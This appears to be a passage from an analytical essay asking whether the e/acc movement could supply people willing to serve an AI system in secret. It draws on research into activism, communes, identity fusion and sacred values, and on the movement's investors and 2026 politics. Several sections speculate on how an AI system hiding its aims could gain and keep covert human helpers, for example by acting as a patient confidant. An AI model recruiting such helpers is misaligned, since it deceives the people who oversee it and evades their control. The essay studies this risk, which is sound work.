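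The fellas raised money for drones, medical supplies and other equipment, and a group called the 69th Sniffing Brigade bought hundreds of vehicles, which volunteers drove to Ukraine in convoys. Some fellas were soldiers at the front, but most gave modest sums and some of their spare time, and risked online abuse or the publication of their names. The drivers took on more danger, but they did so openly, with their own governments on their side.

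NAFO is good evidence against the strongest claim about irony, that people who joke about a cause will give nothing to it. The joke seems to have helped, since it made donors feel like members of a club and made a grim subject bearable. But it did not create the commitment. People who cared about Ukraine were already looking for something to do after the invasion, and a cartoon dog would not have persuaded anyone to buy a truck if the war had ended in its first month.

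Anonymous and boogaloo are famous because some of their members went to prison, so they inevitably make joking movements look more dangerous than they are. Thousands of online communities share jokes that outsiders don't understand, and most never have a member prosecuted. Even within these movements, nobody did anything like covert service as defined here. LulzSec lasted 50 days, Carrillo was free for eight days after his first murder, and Solomon and Teeter were arrested within about three months of meeting the person they believed they were serving. Hammond lasted longest, but he worked from outside the organizations he attacked.

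### What e/acc's jokes are about

Apart from NAFO's founder, who was responding to a war, the people who sacrificed most in these cases had their own reasons or skills before they joined. Hammond was already an anarchist, and Carrillo already had his training and his anger. The joking movement gave them company, targets and encouragement. It also showed them what a member does, and in each case the people who became serious did roughly what the jokes had described. Boogaloo jokes were about shooting federal agents, and Carrillo shot one. LulzSec joked about breaking into computers, and the fellas joked about annoying Russia and arming Ukraine.

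The hero of e/acc's jokes is someone who builds things. Verdon has said that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," because so many talented engineers at big companies had come to feel they were bad people. The movement's motto is "keep building," and its stock image is an engineer up all night with a Diet Coke. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, noticed that people who feel most aligned with e/acc tie their identity to being builders or founders. Someone who took all this completely seriously would start a company. In most of the jokes about opponents, too, a decel is only someone to laugh at and then outcompete.

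Unlike the movement's other jokes, those about a thermodynamic god could lead someone who came to believe them to see himself as a servant, which is closer to what an AI system with secrets would need from a helper. Manifold's 2026 interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* is subtitled "Machine God of Loving Grace." No known adherent has taken the joke that way, and because its god is a law of physics, a believer would have no orders to follow.

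If e/acc's humor led people to serious sacrifice, four and a half years might have been long enough for a case to appear. Carrillo made that move within months, but he had a rifle and a summer of unrest, while people in e/acc have mostly been getting what they want legally. E/acc's founders also do not offer listeners hundreds of hours on an enemy who must be stopped by force. The lack of cases is some evidence that the humor does not lead to sacrifice, but it is weak because the movement has never faced a ban that would test anyone's willingness.

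There has been one small test of whether the founders meant what they said. When Forbes was preparing to name Verdon, its reporters compared recordings of his scientific talks with the voice of Beff Jezos in Twitter's audio rooms, searched financial filings and contacted his investors, who then asked him what he was going to do. He confirmed that he was Beff Jezos and, within weeks, was defending the movement's thermodynamic arguments at length under his own name. He could easily have said that the account was a parody, as its name suggested, and that a serious physicist shouldn't have to answer for it.

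This suggests that he had believed a good deal of it, though not necessarily from the start. He claimed that the early jokes carried deep truths only after the movement had succeeded, and people tend to tidy up the story of their own conversion, as Karas found with a very different group. It is also weak evidence about sacrifice. Verdon disliked losing his anonymity and thought that it exposed him to pressure, but his company announced its $14.1 million in funding later that month. The technology conference Deep Tech Week has since listed him as a speaker under the joke name, in *Beff Jezos*, with "Founder, Extropic" beneath it.

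## What binds people to costly causes, and how much of it the movement has

Verdon may mean what he says, but many sincere people never sacrifice anything for their beliefs. Researchers who study sacrifice have found other things that the people who act have in common: friends in the cause, demanding rules, a feeling of oneness with a group, and values they refuse to give up for money. E/acc makes almost no demands on its members, and they seem to have few close friendships with one another. Nobody has measured how attached they feel to the movement or whether they hold any values they would refuse to give up for money.

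### Friends who are going too

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought hundreds of college students, most of them white northerners, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in makeshift schools. They called the project Freedom Summer. On June 21, while some volunteers were still training in Ohio, Klansmen murdered three workers. Police arrested about a thousand people connected with the project that summer.

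Years later the sociologist Doug McAdam obtained the application forms, which recorded what people had thought and done before they knew how dangerous the summer would be. He compared 720 people who went with 241 who applied and then withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. The two groups hardly differed in strength of belief. In a passage from his book quoted in *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam writes that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than those who withdrew.

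Friends would matter to a student who was frightened by the murders. If he had applied alone, he could withdraw by letter. If his roommate was going too, he would have to explain to his roommate why he was withdrawing, and he would have company on the bus if he went.

The main weakness of the study is that everyone in it had applied. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it still helps determine who becomes a professional. Conviction may similarly lead people to apply but make little difference after that. McAdam's own account is consistent with this, since he thinks belief disposes people to act, while friends and past activism draw them in.

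Biggs (2006), in *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why*, avoided the problem by using a survey that included people who had never volunteered for anything. In early 1962 interviewers visited 30 Black colleges in the South and asked students whether they had joined the sit-ins against segregation. A quarter of them had. One in three of those protesters reported insults, threats or assaults, and police had arrested one in six. Using the answers of 255 students, Biggs estimated how the chance of joining changed for a typical student who was already in college when the sit-ins began:

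| Difference between two otherwise typical students | Lower chance | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rates past race relations as middling, or as the worst imaginable | 26% | 52% |
| Thinks most southern whites want strict segregation, or fewer than half | 35% | 55% |
| Lives in a city without Martin Luther King's network of activist churches, or with it | 24% | 45% |
| Goes to church often, or seldom | 45% | 73% |

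Grievance and optimism both mattered a great deal. The optimism was mistaken, because two-thirds of southern whites favored strict segregation, while only one protester in six thought that a majority did. A student from Alabama said that if he had known how hard it would be, "I never would have done it." Living in a dormitory made no measurable difference, but it is a poor measure of friendship with other protesters, so this does not refute McAdam. The interviews took place after the protests, and protesting may have changed what people believed. Biggs doubts that this explains much, since protesters had met many hostile whites and had little reason to become more hopeful.

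E/acc has plenty of optimism, and Biggs's results suggest that optimism can lead people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Its grievances are much milder. The students lived under segregation every day, while e/acc supporters complain mostly about rules that governments might pass and people who annoy them online. Its members also get little practice in taking risks. Many Freedom Summer volunteers had already picketed or marched, but someone who becomes more involved in e/acc goes from posting to parties and hackathons, and perhaps to founding a company, none of which involves defying the police.

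It is harder to say whether the movement's adherents are friends. They have met in person in San Francisco, London and elsewhere, and The New Atlantis called the movement "close-knit and online" in its early days. Katja Grace wrote on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that it isn't clear that its members talk to each other. Both could be right if a few dozen early members know each other well and most other adherents know none of them.

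No one has mapped these friendships, though it would not be hard. A researcher could ask a few hundred people who use the label to name their five closest friends, then count how many of those friends share the cause. A more informative study would copy McAdam by taking people who planned a major sacrifice for the movement, such as leaving a good job, and comparing those who went through with it to those who backed out.

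Even a dense network might not produce secret helpers. The frightened student's roommate could hold him to his promise only because the roommate knew about it. A friend can hold a covert helper to his promise only if the friend knows the secret, and each friend who is told makes discovery more likely. Friends and relatives recruited only a small minority of the spies in Herbig's study.

### What membership costs

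Groups can also bind people by asking members to make sacrifices. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860, of which nine lasted at least 25 years. The long-lived ones were more likely to make members give up property, private pleasures and contact with outsiders. Kanter argued that people who have sacrificed for a group come to value it more, partly because leaving would mean admitting they had done so for nothing.

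In the 1990s, the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed a different explanation, which he applied to strict churches. Suppose that for every hour the average member of a church puts in, everyone gets back two hours' worth of help and company. Half the members put in eight hours a week and half put in two. The average is five, so everyone gets ten. The casual members come out eight hours ahead and the devoted ones only two.

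Now suppose the church bans drinking and makes its members dress oddly, though neither rule has any use of its own. The burden is equivalent to two hours of work for the devoted members, whose friends all belong to the church, and nine for the casual members, who have a life outside it. The casual members, who were free riding, are now better off outside the church, so they leave. The average contribution rises to eight hours, and the devoted members get sixteen hours' worth of benefit. After subtracting their work and the burden of the rules, they are six hours ahead instead of two.

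Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the taboos and rituals each commune imposed, on the theory that hard demands show who is committed, because uncommitted people would refuse to meet them. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular ones did not. One possible reason is that members can ask what a secular rule is for, while a rule attributed to God is harder to question.

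These findings rest on old records, and a commune that lasted had more time to make rules and leave documents behind. The special role of religion is also in doubt. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and allowed for several influences at once, which most earlier researchers had not. They found that a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land had significant direct effects on survival, but religion did not. However, they tested religion, not strictness, so Iannaccone's argument could still hold.

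A group's survival also doesn't show that its members are willing to break the law. The Shakers gave up sex and private property, and their communities lasted for generations, but they would be an unlikely source of spies. When members meet a group's strict demands, they show that they will make the sacrifices it asks for, but this is weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices it has never asked for.

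Joining e/acc requires no sacrifice. The New Atlantis reports that some well-known supporters added the label to their profiles "as a sign of solidarity," but this takes five seconds and doesn't show whether someone believes in the cause or just likes the joke. The label might hurt someone who works among people worried about AI, though it could help with some investors.

Starting a company doesn't identify believers either, although it is a better candidate for a costly signal because it can take years of work at low pay. Ambitious people start companies whether or not they care about civilization's energy use. A sacrifice would identify believers only if it made no sense without the cause. An engineer who gave up valuable shares to publish his work for everyone would be making such a sacrifice, provided he did not expect fame in return.

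The founders also have almost no way to discipline anyone, so they would have trouble enforcing the kind of costly rule that some churches impose, such as a ban on drinking. When Bayeslord announced that he did not want to see another tweet saying e/acc opposed alignment research, he could not penalize anyone who posted one. He and Verdon can block people on Twitter or make fun of them, but those people can keep the label and start a rival version of e/acc, as Verdon invites people to do.

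Nobody has studied what happens to people who leave the movement. Archived profiles would show how many people who had the label in December 2023 still have it. A researcher could then ask those who dropped it whether anyone got in touch, and whether they lost friends, customers or invitations. If most said no one noticed, the movement has little hold over its members. If many said they had put off dropping the label for fear of losing an investor, it has some hold, though a financial one.

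A loose movement can still contain a strict group. People could join the boogaloo scene just by wearing a Hawaiian shirt, but members of one group within it, the Grizzly Scouts, trained together with weapons. No such group is known in e/acc, but five engineers who shared a house and made demands on each other could become tightly bound without the rest of the movement knowing about them.

### Feeling at one with a group

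Some people seem to need no friends or rules to bind them to a cause, because the group has become part of who they are. In 2005 the psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez began talking about the attacks on New York in 2001 and on the Madrid trains in 2004. They recall in *Comprehensive Identity Fusion Theory* (2024) that they were struggling to understand why anyone would do such things. Their answer was identity fusion, which Gómez (2020) describes as a visceral feeling of oneness with a group.

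A fused person keeps a strong sense of himself and takes an insult to the group personally, whereas an ordinarily loyal soldier may obey because he has stopped thinking of himself as an individual. Researchers can measure fusion in a few minutes. Sometimes they show people pairs of circles, a small one for the self and a large one for the group, and ask which pair fits best. In the most extreme pair, the self is wholly inside the group. More often, they ask how far people agree with statements such as "I am one with my group."

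*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and extreme attitudes or intentions, such as willingness to fight and die for the group, was about 0.5. That is strong by the standards of psychology but leaves many exceptions. If both fusion and willingness follow a bell curve, two-thirds of people with above-average fusion would also have above-average willingness, compared with one-third of everyone else.

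The figure is also probably too high. Most of the studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so something else, such as a taste for dramatic statements, could produce both. Varmann and colleagues say the figure is likely inflated for this reason. The results also varied enormously between studies. Fusion predicted extremism better than ordinary identification with a group in published studies but not in unpublished ones, which may mean that researchers were less likely to publish unfavorable comparisons. Participants were also mostly stating intentions, and people can say on a questionnaire that they would die for Spain without taking any risk.

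Some evidence does come from people who had made sacrifices for a cause. Imprisoned jihadists reported more fusion and had made greater sacrifices than Muslims imprisoned for crimes unrelated to terrorism. In 2014 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues asked Libyan rebels whether they felt most fused with their battalion or their family. Forty-five percent of front-line fighters chose the battalion, compared with 28 percent of those in support roles. But fighting together can create fusion, so this does not prove that anyone went to the front because of it.

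Nobody has given these questions to e/acc supporters. A useful study would ask them about several groups, because someone may feel at one with his company or with "builders" in general and care little about e/acc itself. It would also involve a real cost, such as letting participants give up their payment for the study to support the cause, and repeat the questions a year later, because fusion tends to last. When researchers followed Spaniards through events such as a corruption scandal in the royal family, average fusion with the country fell, but the people who had been most fused mostly remained so. If e/acc scores rose and fell with the news about AI, they would be measuring enthusiasm rather than fusion.

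Varmann and colleagues suggest that threat and conflict may activate the dangerous side of fusion, which could otherwise lie dormant. If so, a survey taken in calm times would understate what people might do after a worldwide ban on AI training. The survey could also overstate it, because people claim to be willing to take more risks than they actually take.

The most relevant finding for an AI system that wanted helpers is about people who fuse with a group they don't belong to. Their fusion correlated with extreme attitudes at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for fusion with one's own country, though the higher figure came from only ten results. In one set of studies, foreigners who had gone to fight alongside the Kurds felt more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. A person who came to see AI systems as an oppressed people might feel something similar. That person need not be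 an accelerationist, since Field found more concern for the welfare of AI systems among safety researchers than in industry. But believing that a being can suffer is very different from feeling at one with it, and Varmann and colleagues included only fusion with human beings.

### Values people refuse to sell

Ideas can also bind people directly, if people come to treat a value as something no one may trade. The anthropologist Scott Atran and others call these sacred values, whether or not they involve religion. In a study published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. In the basic deal for settlers, Israel would give up nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza in return for peace. Some settlers saw a version that added a large sum of American aid, and others saw one in which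 the Palestinians would give up a sacred claim of their own, the right of refugees to return.

Settlers who thought the land important but negotiable disliked the deal less when it came with money, as an economist would expect. Among the 46 percent who thought it was never permissible to give up the land, the money increased anger and support for violence against the deal, because it looked like a bribe. The symbolic concession made them less angry. Palestinians with sacred values showed the same pattern.

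Atran and his colleagues later combined this idea with identity fusion. They argue that the people most willing to make extreme sacrifices are "devoted actors," who hold a sacred value and are fused with a group that shares it. In interviews with frontline fighters in Iraq, they found that the most committed would put such values before their families.

Critics reply that people often hold their values less absolutely than they say. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that many people who claimed they would never trade a value changed their minds when asked to think of cases where the harm was tiny or unlikely and the benefit large. People may also say "never" as a bargaining position. Refusing an imaginary deal involves no risk, so the angry settlers had not shown that they would risk anything.

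E/acc's doctrine seems badly suited to producing sacred values. It ranks everything by energy use, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss. A consistent believer should gladly accept a slow year in return for a much faster decade. The movement's heroes also make deals for a living.

Some adherents may still treat a value as absolute, even though the doctrine does not require it. Verdon seems to do so when he says he would prefer death to a world government, and when he talks of a right to own computing power. Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is murder also sounds absolute, since most people would not accept money to overlook a murder. But people often say such things in interviews, and only a test could show whether they mean them.

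A test could follow the design of the settlers' study. Researchers could offer e/acc supporters an imaginary deal in which the government licenses all large training runs and in return cancels the rest of its AI rules. One group would see only this deal. A second would also be offered $100 billion for AI startups, and a third would instead be offered a public admission by leading safety advocates that they had been wrong to call for pauses. If the money made supporters like the deal more, they would be treating freedom to train AI as an ordinary interest. If the money made them angrier and the admission calmed them, at least some of them would hold that freedom sacred, though the test would not show whether they would go to prison for it.

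### Moral conviction about AI

Psychologists have started doing something like this with the general public, though mostly by looking for moral conviction among people who oppose AI. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the headlines treated AI as a moral issue slightly more than they did vaccines or genetically modified food. This moral framing rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

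The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, legal advice and romantic companionship. Most of those who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. People's views on the different uses were also correlated, which suggests a general moral reaction more than separate worries about each product.

The researchers also checked whether these views affected behavior. Some participants later did a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on moral conviction used AI 42 percent less, even though the survey had taken place up to 573 days earlier. This is better evidence than a stated intention because people gave up a benefit, but the benefit was small, so the result is weak evidence of who would accept a prison sentence.

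These convictions are also not typical. An earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* states that most participants did not oppose using AI at all. In August 2026, Inzlicht likewise described the people who moralize AI as a loud minority when he introduced a follow-up essay, Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley found that most resistance to automating jobs depends on how well AI works. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about a total of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. With AI as it was in 2025, the public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations. When the researchers described AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person, the figure rose to 58 percent. The public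 still did not support automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. So the same person may object to an AI priest on principle but to an AI accountant only because it makes mistakes.

None of this measures conviction among accelerationists, so the best evidence of moral conviction about AI still concerns its opponents. No one has yet asked supporters the equivalent question, which is whether they would still want AI to advance as fast as possible if it turned out to harm most people. A supporter who said yes would keep his conviction despite bad news. He would be more useful to an AI system with something to hide than a supporter who said no, who favors AI because of what he expects from it and could change his mind. Garry Tan's talk of human abundance points to a no, while the founders' "will of the universe" could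 support a yes.

### People who act alone

Weak bonds don't make a movement safe, because some people have taken extreme risks with hardly any bonds at all. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, lived alone in a cabin in Montana and belonged to no movement. He sent or planted 16 bombs over 17 years, and the FBI found him only after his brother recognized his ideas in the manifesto newspapers had published. He kept his secret and kept going for far longer than most of the spies in Herbig's study. Someone who counted his friends, or looked for a strict group he belonged to, would have missed him.

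Identity fusion may explain some of these cases. In *When group membership gets personal*, Swann and colleagues distinguish local fusion, with people one knows, from extended fusion, with a large group whose members may be strangers. In extended fusion, people feel toward strangers in the group something like what they feel toward friends. A lonely engineer who has never been to an e/acc party could therefore feel at one with the movement, or with future generations.

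However, lone offenders are often less isolated than they seem. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that about 64 percent had told friends or relatives that they meant to do something. Those offenders would have failed at covert service before they started. But more than 40 are not known to have told anyone close to them, so the objection can't be dismissed.

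Working alone is also easier than covert service in some respects. Kaczynski chose his own targets and had no job to keep. A helper inside an AI laboratory would have to get along with colleagues while deceiving them, and do what someone else wanted when they wanted it. The helper would need to live without friends in the cause yet cooperate closely with whoever directs them. That combination is probably rarer than either trait alone.

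Ana Montes spied for Cuba without a movement to keep her committed, but she needed a friend to get started and someone to report to. The friend, from graduate school, introduced her to Cuban intelligence in 1984 and went with her on a secret trip to Cuba the following year. After that, she reported to her handlers.

An AI system might supply both. A chatbot encouraged Chail in his plan to kill the Queen, and a more capable system could be a patient confidant for years. It could also remind its helper of his promises, as the roommate did for the Freedom Summer volunteer, without adding another person who might reveal the secret. It is unknown whether anyone would form a bond with an AI system strong enough to risk prison for it. If people can, e/acc's weak social ties offer less protection than they seem to, because the helper's commitment would depend on his bond with the AI system and not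 on his ties to other members.

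## Investors and political allies

E/acc has had money and powerful admirers almost from the start. Some of the richest investors in technology have praised it, and since January 2025 the US government has pursued much of what its supporters want. People who serve a cause in secret have often belonged to poor, outlawed or losing groups. Supporters of faster AI have had little reason to see themselves that way, so working in secret may be pointless for them. But their connections could also get believers into jobs that would be useful to someone directing them in secret.

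### Who praised the movement and who paid

Forbes named Verdon in December 2023 in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). The article reported that Garry Tan had called him "brother," Elon Musk had answered his memes with three fire emojis, and several dozen other prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with e/acc. The New Atlantis mentions interest from the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and from Jim O'Neill, an investor and former official who became deputy secretary of the US health department in 2025.

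Investment in Verdon's company, Extropic, is better evidence of support than praise. The company raised $14.1 million in its first large funding round. SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build 'physics-based computing' hardware for generative AI* (2023) reports that Kindred Ventures led the round, joined by six other firms and more than a dozen smaller backers, including executives at Adobe and Shopify. Deep Tech Week also lists Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere and Balaji Srinivasan, who popularized the "network states" that Verdon and Bayeslord hoped for in their founding post. Neither Andreessen's firm nor Tan's is among the named investors, so it appears that the firms of the two most famous men to adopt the effective accelerationist label did not invest in its founder's company.

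Extropic designs chips that use random electrical noise. A language model generates text by calculating how likely each possible next word is and picking one at random, with likelier words picked more often. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress the noise in its transistors, then does more arithmetic to produce numbers that look random. Extropic's chip uses the noise directly to make the random choice. The company expects this to cut the energy use of some AI tasks by "orders of magnitude."

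In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times what it had raised in 2023. The company had tested a prototype, the X0, and was moving to its first production-scale chip, the Z1. The money would help it connect many Z1 chips, measure their performance on standard AI tasks, and make a later version in an American factory. The letter is not binding, and the company must still negotiate the final agreements and meet its milestones.

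Verdon said he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration." This fits poorly with his distrust of central planning, as does Extropic's argument in its announcement that federal money and orders built the American chip industry. He could reply that he accepts a government making a few broad choices, but picking one chip company out of many is a rather narrow choice, and his company stands to gain from it.

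### When belief pays

Verdon thinks civilization should turn energy into as much intelligence as it can, and he sells chips for that purpose. Andreessen thinks technology should advance with few rules, and he invests in technology companies. Each man would say and do much the same things whether he sincerely believed in the cause or only wanted to get richer, so his public support for it is weak evidence of either motive.

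The same problem affects everyone who uses the label. Suppose that 10 of 100 investors believe in e/acc and all 10 put it in their profiles. Half of the other 90 do the same because founders seem to like it. Only 10 of the 55 investors with the label, or 18 percent, are believers. If the label starts to lose them business, and the 10 believers keep it but only two of the others do, then 10 of 12, or 83 percent, are believers. The label is better evidence of commitment when using it does people some harm, and it has mostly done investors little.

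Large gifts don't settle whether donors would make sacrifices for a cause, because the donors may also profit from the result. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI rules, according to campaign filings described in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If, for example, their firm's funds held $10 billion worth of AI companies and the partners kept a fifth of any gain, a 2.5 percent rise in value from lighter rules would earn the partners $50 million, as much as the two men gave together.

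AI companies that ask for regulation face the same suspicion. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has accused them of "regulatory capture," meaning they want rules that would protect them from competitors.

A financial interest doesn't prove insincerity, because people also invest in what they already believe in. Verdon gave up a secure career for an idea about physics, and any profit he now makes from it may be a result of his belief. Useful evidence would come from cases where belief and profit conflict, such as a founder turning down a large government contract because it gave officials too much control over computing. No prominent adherent is known to have faced such a choice and taken the less profitable option.

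### What exposure cost Verdon

Verdon hid his identity for about a year and a half before Forbes published it on December 1, 2023. The aftermath is limited evidence of how much a leading adherent loses when a secret comes out.

He kept his job, since he ran the company, and he kept his funding. Three days after the article, he announced the new money and described Extropic's plans in a blog post that BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million* calls "cryptic". Investors usually spend weeks negotiating a round like this, so they had almost certainly agreed before Forbes published. The announcement therefore shows only that they did not back out. The Commerce Department's letter is better evidence, because by 2026 any official could have looked up who he was.

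Verdon's reputation suffered little among the people he needed. The day after the Forbes article, he posted a photo of himself under his real name. Best of AI's summary of the article mentions some criticism from inside e/acc but says he meant to keep using the Beff Jezos persona. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, then had him on his podcast. Lonsdale's introduction to the episode, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, gives Verdon's real name and Twitter handle side by side and praises his work in physics. But Extropic's July 2026 announcement mentions neither e/acc nor Beff Jezos, so he may think the persona is less useful with government officials.

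What happened to his following is less clear. The follower count given earlier for the Jezos account dates from the month of the Forbes article, so it may include onlookers as well as supporters. He did not become obscure, though. His 2026 interview with Manifold was also a recording session for a documentary called *Machine God*.

Verdon seems to have lost little besides his privacy when he was exposed. His case is a poor guide to what would happen to a covert helper, because he had broken no law and his investors liked what he had been hiding. Readers also knew that "Beff Jezos" was a false name, whereas an engineer caught secretly working for an AI system would have deceived his employer and colleagues, and could not expect the same support from investors. Other adherents may have wrongly concluded from the episode that people who come out of hiding do well.

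### From the 2024 election to the summer of 2026

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz said they would support Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. He had already chosen Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, to direct his policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the policy Sacks helped design as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers, and treating China as a greater danger than an AI catastrophe. This policy is accelerationist but doesn't depend on e/acc doctrine, since a person can want America to beat China without any view on thermodynamics or on whether machines should succeed us. Informal polling in 2023 found e/acc's adherents evenly split between left and right, so a few investors, not the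 movement as a whole, initially chose the alliance with Trump.

Sacks left the White House after Trump's first year but now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, on which Andreessen also sits. His influence was clear in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the administration so much that officials considered making companies submit their most powerful models for review 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long in AI, and Trump weakened the plan. In June he signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could see new models up to 30 days before release.

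In a later and much harsher move by the same administration, the Commerce Department used export controls, laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. Anthropic could not offer them again until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government had in practice begun to license AI models.

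E/acc's founders had warned for years about governments controlling who may use powerful AI, but the order did not turn Verdon against the administration that issued it. Four weeks after the models returned, he publicly thanked the administration for its planned support of Extropic.

But he had little reason to be angry on Anthropic's behalf. Accelerationists tend to see Anthropic as the home of the doomers, and many probably enjoyed its difficulties. Their loyalty to the alliance would be tested more if the Commerce Department withdrew an open-source model or stopped Extropic from selling its chips.

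### The "hoax"

In September 2026, the pace of AI development became a national argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, though he said he did not mean stopping. Musk, who had once enjoyed Beff Jezos's memes, also agreed, writing "Dario is right."

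On September 14, Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). "The whole thing is a hoax." The audience gave him a loud reception. In a burst of social media posts that day, Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

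Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Vice President JD Vance similarly told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein.

Sacks and Vance objected to government rules but were content for a company to slow down by its own choice. A strict e/acc believer could not take this position, because anyone who shares Andreessen's view that delaying AI is a form of murder should object to the delay itself, whoever chooses it. Since the government's policy is mainly about who decides and e/acc is about speed, the two agree only as long as companies want to go fast.

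E/acc's founders also had no visible part in the argument. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects reactions from that week and quotes Barack Obama, Sacks, Vance, three heads of AI companies and an OpenAI researcher, but neither Verdon nor Bayeslord. This fits Katja Grace's suspicion that the movement is smaller than its reputation suggests.

### Official memes against effective altruism

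Officials adopted the movement's favorite enemy, effective altruism. In mid-September, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." On September 16, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump raising his fist in front of the Pentagon. The caption said that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Mathur (2026) opens *P(doom)* with this picture and asks how things got to that point. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes the post as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that one of his under secretaries called their ideology dangerous.

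E/acc took its name partly to mock effective altruism, so its members could feel that the government had joined in the mockery. But they did not necessarily write the government's posts. The administration had its own dispute with Anthropic, several of whose early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, and it was campaigning in an election.

A memo by a political adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House that month, should have made e/acc's founders less comfortable. It presented effective altruism as a cult and Amodei as one of its builders. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, quote the memo's charge that effective altruists put "possible machine minds over Americans." The memo also attacked the idea of giving digital minds protections similar to civil rights.

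By the adviser's standard, Verdon and Bayeslord are at least as objectionable as the people he was attacking, because they have no allegiance to biological life. The alliance between e/acc and the administration survives partly because the administration does not need to read e/acc's doctrine. The administration would not support an adherent who wanted to help an AI system for its own sake.

The administration soon changed course again. On September 29, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and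 SpaceX have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

Verdon has said that independent auditors will appear without government help, so he could accept the auditing and regret only the deadline. Neither he nor Bayeslord was a party to the accord, which is not legally binding. A company that ignored it would mainly risk the president's displeasure.

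### What the election money bought

Andreessen and Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025 with about $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also major donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It works through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Basu also reports that Sacks blessed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules. Basu does not name the operation, which may be separate from Leading the Future.

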